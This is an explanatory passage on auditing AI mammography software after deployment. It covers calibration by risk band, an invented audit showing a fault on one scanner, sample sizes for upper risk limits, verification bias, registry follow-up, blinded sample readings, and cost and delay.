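In a simple audit, the hospital saves the AI's original score, the software version, the scanner and the site for every examination, before anyone can change these records. It groups the examinations into bands of stated risk. Once the outcomes are known, it compares the number of cancers expected from the scores in each band with the number that occurred.

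The boundaries between bands should fall where decisions change. In screening, one boundary could be the score below which the AI clears a mammogram. If the product gives only a rank or a suspicion score, the hospital first needs a table that converts scores to cancer rates. Without one, it can use last year's rate in each band as the expected rate. This will show whether the rates have changed, but not whether last year's scores meant what the manufacturer implied.

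Here is an invented audit of 20,000 screened women:

| Stated risk | Women | Average stated risk | Expected cancers | Observed cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 12,000 | 0.025% | 3 | 4 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 6,000 | 0.4% | 24 | 25 |
| 1% to 5% | 1,600 | 2.5% | 40 | 38 |
| Above 5% | 400 | 12.5% | 50 | 49 |

These results look excellent. But the hospital has two scanners, and the same cancers look different when it separates them:

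| | Risk below 1%: expected | Risk below 1%: observed | Risk 1% or more: expected | Risk 1% or more: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 21 | 16 | 72 | 69 |
| Scanner B | 6 | 13 | 18 | 18 |

On scanner B, cancer was more than twice as common among low-scoring women as their scores implied. If the scores were right, chance would produce 13 or more cancers in this group in fewer than 1% of audits. The problem is easy to miss unless the results are broken down by both scanner and score. It doesn't show in the overall table because scanner A's errors went the other way. Scanner B had 31 cancers in total against an expected 24, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

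The hospital should repeat the comparison for each site, software version and patient group, such as women with dense breasts. But the more comparisons it makes, the more likely it is that one will look bad by chance. With 20 independent groups and perfectly calibrated scores, the chance that at least one looks as bad as scanner B is about one in six. A bad result is therefore a reason to look at the images and check the next few months of data, but it doesn't prove there is a fault.

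An audit should test uncertainty estimates separately. If the software labels some cases "uncertain", its scores should be worse at distinguishing women with cancer from women without it in those cases, as they were in the Dutch deferral study. The audit should also count the examinations that the AI declined to assess, by scanner and by patient group, because excluding difficult cases can make the software's performance look better.

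Someone also has to be able to act on the audit's results. The text put to the ACR's Council recommends deciding who has the authority to take an AI out of use. It would also help to agree in advance on which results would lead to its removal, since a bad result is easy to excuse after the fact.

### How many cases are enough?

A hospital might want to show that lesions its AI calls "probably benign" have a cancer risk of no more than 2%, the limit for BI-RADS category 3. Following every such lesion and finding no cancer in the first 50 would not be enough to show this, because the same result would occur about 8% of the time even if the true risk were 5%.

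The usual standard is a 95% one-sided upper limit, the risk at which a result this good would occur only 5% of the time. With no cancers in *n* cases, the upper limit *p* is the solution of:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For a limit of 2%, *n* = log(0.05) / log(0.98), which is 148.3. The hospital therefore needs 149 consecutive cases without a cancer. (A handy approximation is that the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases.) The requirement grows quickly if a cancer turns up or if the limit is lower:

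| Upper limit | Cases needed with no cancers | Cases needed with one cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,700 |
| 0.03% | 9,985 | About 15,800 |

The last row applies to Transpara's "low" band, whose stated cancer rate is 3 in 10,000. A 2% limit would be useless there because it is higher than the average woman's risk at screening.

Even 149 cases are too few for most purposes. If the AI is doing well and the true risk is 1%, the chance of finding no cancer in 149 cases is only 22%, so a good product would usually fail. The hospital would do better to plan for a larger sample and allow for some cancers in it. With six cancers in 600 cases, the observed risk is 1% and the upper limit is just under 2%.

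Small patient groups are even harder to audit. In a group of 1,000 screened women, an AI with accurate scores would predict about six cancers. Suppose the hospital investigates whenever it finds 11 or more, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time if the scores were accurate. If the true risk were double what the scores implied, the hospital would miss the error about a third of the time.

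Pooling data is the best answer to this. There is again a precedent in mammography, where the FDA approved an alternative standard in 2009 that lets several facilities combine their audits if they meet certain criteria. Pooling works better for software than for people. A radiologist who reads 1,000 screening mammograms a year will find only about five cancers, and other radiologists' results can't show how accurate that radiologist is. But a hundred hospitals may run the same version of the same AI. By combining their data, they could test it on each type of scanner within months of the outcomes arriving, which no single hospital could do. They would have to pool by version and scanner, because an overall average would hide the kind of fault found in the invented audit.

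### The cancers nobody looked for

All these calculations depend on the hospital knowing who had cancer. It usually finds out for women with high scores, because they have further tests and often a biopsy, but women whom the AI clears rarely have either. Statisticians call this verification bias, and Humpherys and Jones point out that it also affects BI-RADS categories, since doctors usually monitor category 3 lesions but biopsy category 4 lesions.

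A hypothetical programme screens 50,000 women, 300 of whom have cancer. The AI clears 30,000 women, including 15 with cancer. By the time of the audit, only five of those 15 have been diagnosed.

| | What the audit finds | The truth |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer rate among cleared women | 0.017% | 0.05% |
| Share of cancers that the AI cleared | 5 of 290 (1.7%) | 15 of 300 (5%) |

The AI looks three times as safe as it is. Even if it accurately put these women's risk at 0.05%, that estimate would seem too high, and a developer who recalibrated the AI on these data would lower its scores. More women would then score low enough to be cleared, fewer would be tested, and the AI would look even safer in the next audit.

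Leaving out everyone without a biopsy causes the opposite error. If 50 of the cleared women had a biopsy because of a lump or another symptom, and five of them had cancer, the measured cancer rate would be 10%. PIOPED had a milder version of this problem, because many patients with low-probability scans never had angiography.

#### Follow-up and cancer registries

Waiting helps an audit find missed cancers, since most cancers eventually cause symptoms or show up at a later screen. The US audit counts diagnoses within one year, while MASAI followed women for two. A longer wait finds more of the missed cancers but also adds some that weren't there at the original screen, so counting every later diagnosis as a miss would be unfair to the AI. Radiologists can review the original mammograms to see which cancers were visible, with some allowance for hindsight.

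A hospital's own records also miss women who move away or go elsewhere for treatment. Under the federal rule, facilities investigate cancers that become known to them, but they may not learn of every case. Regional or national cancer registries fill much of this gap because they record diagnoses wherever they occur. However, registry data can arrive late, records can be hard to match, and undiagnosed cancers don't appear at all.

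#### Blinded sample readings

A faster method is to have radiologists read a random sample of the examinations that the AI cleared. The radiologists shouldn't know that the AI cleared these examinations, since the "normal" label in the German study may have made radiologists less careful. Mixing the sample into the ordinary worklist, with examinations that the AI didn't clear, would hide which ones it cleared.

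Cancers are so rare in this group that simple random sampling is inefficient. If radiologists read a random 3,000 of the 30,000 cleared examinations, there is a 21% chance that the sample contains none of the 15 cancers. Sampling more heavily near the threshold is more efficient because missed cancers are probably more common there. The programme could read the same number of examinations by taking 40% of the 5,000 highest-scoring cleared examinations and 4% of the other 25,000.

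To estimate the total, the programme divides the number of cancers found in each group's sample by the share of that group's examinations it sampled. Four cancers in the first group and none in the second would give 4 / 0.4, or 10. One cancer in the second group would raise the estimate to 35, because that cancer stands for 25. A single such case isn't cause for alarm, but the programme should examine it closely.

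Sample readings can't find every error, because radiologists might miss the same cancers that the AI finds hard. The readings work best alongside patient follow-up, which is slower but doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the image.

### Cost and delay

The reading adds little work. In a programme with double reading, clearing 30,000 examinations saves 60,000 readings, so reading a sample of 3,000 once gives back 5% of the saving. The other burdens are harder to estimate. If radiologists recalled 2% of the sample, 60 women would have further tests, and on average about four of them would have cancer. A small hospital may also lack the staff to match records, chase missing outcomes and analyse the results. In Health Imaging's *ACR Assess-AI national data registry tracks performance of clinical algorithms*, Christoph Wald of the ACR argues that the registry spares practices from building their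 own monitoring and calls it "quite cost effective". That is plausible, but the ACR is judging its own product, and adding outcomes to the registry would make it cost more to run.

Delay is the bigger problem. Under the US rule, a new facility has up to 12 months to begin its first audit and another 12 to complete it. By then the hospital may have installed a new version of the AI, and the audit would cover software it no longer uses. An annual outcome audit is therefore too slow to be the only safeguard.

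Some faults can be detected much sooner because finding them doesn't require outcomes. At the flag rates in the Swiss study, 200 women would produce about 47 flags on a Siemens scanner and 10 on a Philips one, a difference that a busy site could notice within a few days. A hospital can compare the scores from each scanner every week, and again after any upgrade, at almost no cost. These checks can't replace outcomes, because a shift might only mean that the patients have changed, and stable scores might be consistently wrong. But the hospital can use them to decide when to stop relying on a threshold while it investigates.

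How much auditing is worthwhile depends on what the AI is allowed to decide. If it only reorders a worklist, weekly score checks and an occasional comparison with reports may be enough, since a radiologist reads every scan. Having radiologists read a sample of scans matters most when the AI clears examinations on its own, because otherwise nobody looks at the images. If a programme can't have radiologists read 5% of the examinations the AI would clear, it probably shouldn't let the AI clear them.
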